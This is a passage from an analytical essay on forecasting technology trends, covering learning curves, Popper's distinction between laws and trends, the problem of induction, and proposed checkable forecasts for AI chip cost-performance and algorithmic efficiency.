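| 5 | 1 | 10 | 48 | 48 | 100 |

American military production also rose and then declined during the Second World War. According to INET Oxford, an economics research institute, this let researchers separate the effects of current production, cumulative production and time. Demand came largely from the war rather than from falling prices, so there is less risk of mistaking higher production for a cause of lower costs when it was an effect. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) found that production experience and outside technological progress contributed roughly equally to lower costs.

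This is much better evidence that experience lowers costs than a curve that fits well when production grows steadily. But it concerns wartime goods, not chips, and "progress from outside" includes every cause of lower costs that follows time instead of production. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) also warns that when production is a curve's only variable, its estimated effect includes savings that came from research. Separating the two requires data on research budgets, which analysts often lack.

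The AI boom may offer a comparable test for chips, because memory makers are rapidly shifting capacity to high-bandwidth memory. The cost of making a gigabyte of it should fall faster than before if experience matters, but at the same pace if only time does. Researchers would need the makers' production costs, since the shortage has distorted prices, and would have to allow for any extra research the boom has financed.

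### Laws and trends

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper criticized thinkers who believed they had found laws that determine the course of history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he distinguished laws from trends. A scientific law is universal and conditional, meaning that a certain result follows wherever certain conditions hold. A trend is a fact about a particular time and place, and it can stop or reverse when conditions change. Popper gave technical progress as an example of a trend that encourages people to confuse trends with laws.

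Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* reproduces Karl Popper's example of a thread that can carry only one pound and breaks when someone hangs two pounds on it. The prediction that it will break follows from a law about such threads and two facts, the kind of thread and the weight. Someone who merely extends a trend has no law and often forgets the conditions the trend depends on.

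Clock speeds illustrate the difference. They stopped rising because voltage stopped falling, which was one of the conditions for Dennard scaling. The rule itself remained valid because it applies only when its conditions are met.

Popper accepted that some unconditional forecasts succeed. Astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system is isolated from other systems and repeats its motions. The chip industry depends on customers, researchers and trade policy, so it is not isolated, and its development does not repeat.

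He still saw some use in trends, and advised looking for the conditions that sustain a trend and imagining how it could end. For chips, those conditions include research effort that grows by about 7% a year and a market large enough to pay for ever more expensive factories. "Transistor counts will double every two years" then becomes "they will double every two years if research keeps growing at this rate and no physical limit intervenes." Researchers can learn something from the second version even after the trend ends. If research stopped growing and the doubling continued for decades, that would cast serious doubt on the theory that growth depends on more research.

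Popper argued that nobody can test a universal law by observing a single historical process, just as watching one caterpillar does not reveal that it will become a butterfly. But technology has many histories. Farmer and Lafond accept that each technology has its own story, yet they tested one general model on 53 of them. Their sample is biased towards technologies that improved, but it answers the objection that there is only one case.

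Popper also argued that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge. Anyone who could describe next year's algorithm, for example, would already have it. A forecaster may still be able to predict the rate of improvement without knowing the improvements, much as an insurer can estimate the number of house fires without knowing which houses will burn. This works best when progress consists of many small gains, as it did for some solvers, and works badly when a problem's algorithm has improved only once or twice.

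### Confidence without proof

A trend might end even if all its known conditions hold. In 1739, David Hume asked the more general question of why past experience should justify any belief about the future. *The Problem of Induction*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out his argument. Logic alone cannot show that the future will resemble the past, because supposing that it won't involves no contradiction. Defending such predictions by saying they have worked before is circular, because it assumes that past success is a guide to future success.

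Philosophers have replied that a belief can be reasonable without proof. P. F. Strawson argued that being reasonable means matching confidence to the strength of the evidence. Hans Reichenbach compared induction to an operation that may not save a patient but is the only treatment that could. Critics object that his argument guarantees success only in the long run, if at all, but people need predictions about the near future.

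Gerhard Schurz's proposal is closer to what forecasters do. He recommends comparing prediction methods by their past success and combining their predictions accordingly. Hindcasts measure that success, and in them a random walk has predicted better than a fixed trend line. But they extend no more than 20 years ahead and do not include algorithms, so they justify much less confidence in longer forecasts or in forecasts about algorithms.

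A claim that growth will continue should also give an end date, such as 2036, so that people can check it then. Hardware cannot improve exponentially forever because of physical limits.

### A forecast for AI chips

If Epoch AI's estimate of 49% growth a year holds, the average performance per dollar of the AI chips sold should rise by a factor of 1.49², or 2.2, between the last quarter of 2026 and the last quarter of 2028. The ends of the confidence interval, 36% and 66%, give factors of 1.9 and 2.8. The first of these quarters began in October 2026, so a forecaster who publishes the prediction that month cannot choose it to fit the result.

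The range from 1.9 to 2.8 is too narrow for a forecast. Epoch AI obtained it by repeatedly resampling twelve past quarters and refitting the line, so it shows how uncertain the average growth rate was over that period. A forecast must also allow for new shocks, such as a delayed chip or a shortage, and for possible changes in the growth rate itself. Farmer and Lafond cite several studies in which ranges based on the scatter around a fitted line proved too narrow.

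Epoch AI's own data contain four overlapping two-year periods, in which performance per dollar grew by factors of 1.7, 2.3, 2.6 and 2.6. The first factor is outside the range. A forecaster who extended the 6% yearly growth seen up to mid-2024 would have predicted a 9% rise over the next 18 months, but the actual increase was 2.4-fold.

The hindcasts suggest a more realistic range. Farmer and Lafond found a relationship between how fast a technology improves and how volatile its progress is. For a technology improving at 49% a year, this relationship gives yearly shocks with a standard deviation of about 0.32 on a logarithmic scale. Adding the uncertainty from having less than three years of data gives a 90% range for two years of growth of roughly a factor of 0.8 to 5.9. This range is rough because it uses the volatility of other technologies and assumes independent shocks.

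| Growth over two years | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Below 0.8-fold | Evidence against steady growth of 49% a year |
| 0.8- to 1.9-fold | Slower than forecast, but shocks could explain it |
| 1.9- to 2.8-fold | Consistent with the forecast |
| 2.8- to 5.9-fold | Faster than forecast, but shocks could explain it |
| Above 5.9-fold | Evidence that growth has sped up |

Even if the claim is right, about one result in ten should fall outside the wider range. A result inside the narrower range would not prove the claim either, because rival claims predict almost the same thing. Over two years, doubling every two years gives growth by a factor of 2.0, and doubling every two and a half years gives 1.7. Popper valued risky predictions, which would probably fail if the theory were wrong, and this forecast is not very risky in that sense.

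Repeated forecasts would be more informative. If 49% were the right average for annual growth, and shocks were independent and equally likely to help or hurt, growth would fall short of that rate in six successive two-year periods only once in 64 times. A growth rate that kept falling would suggest an S-curve. But such evidence accumulates slowly. With yearly shocks of 0.32, the gap between 49% annual growth and doubling every two and a half years would take about 28 years to reach two standard deviations. With the smaller shocks typical of transistor costs, it would take about 16 years.

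The forecaster also has to decide in advance how to measure growth, including whether to adjust for inflation. Without that adjustment, Epoch AI's growth rate is 45%, which gives a factor of 2.1. Google's chips create a larger problem. Epoch AI values them at Google's cost, but Google and Broadcom have recently begun selling them to outside customers. If Epoch AI switched to the sale price during the forecast period, measured performance per dollar could fall even if the chips hadn't changed.

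These rules matter because people can almost always explain away a failed forecast. The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued against Popper that if astronomers had not found Neptune where Newton's theory predicted it, they would have blamed something else, such as interference from the atmosphere. A defender of steady hardware growth could similarly blame export controls or Nvidia's profit margin. Both affect performance per dollar, so neither should excuse a failed forecast of it. A forecaster who wants to exclude their effects should predict a different measure, such as performance per watt.

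### A yearly test for algorithms

For AI algorithms, researchers could retrain old and new methods every year on the same data, at several levels of compute. They could then measure the gain as Gundlach and colleagues do, as a function f(C), where the new method needs compute C/f(C) to match the old method's result at compute C. This gain can vary with scale, which a single yearly multiplier can hide.

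The next table shows hypothetical results over three years for two kinds of progress. In one, researchers keep finding improvements that double efficiency at every scale. In the other, they make a single discovery in the first year, and its advantage grows roughly as C^0.3.

| Compute used by the old method | Gains in years 1, 2 and 3 with steady new ideas | Gains in years 1, 2 and 3 with one discovery |
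|---|---|---|
| 10^17 operations | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 |
| 10^19 operations | 2, 4, 8 | 8, 8, 8 |
| 10^21 operations | 2, 4, 8 | 32, 32, 32 |

If researchers measured only one scale each year and increased compute a hundredfold each time, the single discovery would produce gains of 2, 8 and 32, the misleading exponential described earlier. Measuring every scale every year would expose the mistake. Algorithms would be improving exponentially only if the gain at a fixed scale kept growing by a similar percentage each year, and it would take a decade or more of measurements to show that. One jump followed by years of little change would be evidence against exponential improvement, as would yearly gains that kept shrinking.

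Old and new methods should get the same amount of tuning before they are compared. Gundlach and colleagues trained their LSTMs without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network to stop it from memorizing its data. Memorization was not a serious risk with so much text, and leaving dropout out materially improved the results. Using dropout, as older recipes did, would have overstated the Transformer's advantage. Researchers should also test complete recipes, because gains from separate components do not simply multiply.

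Estimates from several teams would also help. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer was about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at 2017 levels of compute. Epoch AI's 2024 study attributed a 60-fold gain to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, and another team estimated a 20- to 50-fold gain at around 10^19 operations. All of these estimates are large, but the highest is almost four times the lowest.

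Using the same data for every method isolates the effect of algorithms. To measure the contribution of better data, researchers would repeat the whole experiment with old and new training text. The main obstacle is the cost of compute, about 99% of which would go to the largest runs if the scales were a hundredfold apart. The results would also cover only published methods unless companies submitted their own. A similar test for solvers would be much cheaper. An independent group could choose the problems before developers write the new versions, then run the old and new versions on the same computer.

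### Evidence that falls short of proof

A plausible theory can be wrong, and Kurzweil's feedback between computers and knowledge produces steady exponential growth only under one exact assumption. But without theories, researchers would not know which conditions to watch or which experiments could distinguish one cause from another.

Charts with hand-picked points are weak evidence because whoever draws them can choose the growth rate by choosing the points. They can still suggest a hypothesis worth testing. Moore's 1965 graph of five Fairchild products proved very little, but it led to a forecast with a number and a date, which people could check ten years later.

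Companies know about methods that outsiders have never seen, so an unpublished figure such as Amodei's guess of a fourfold yearly gain may be better informed than public estimates. But outsiders cannot tell which improvements the figure includes or whether it counts some of them twice. The figure is a good reason to investigate, and it would be much stronger evidence if the company let independent researchers rerun the old and new methods.

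A large gain on one benchmark cannot establish a general rate of improvement. Grötschel's 43,000-fold example shows that faster machines are not the only source of gains, but the average linear program improved much less.
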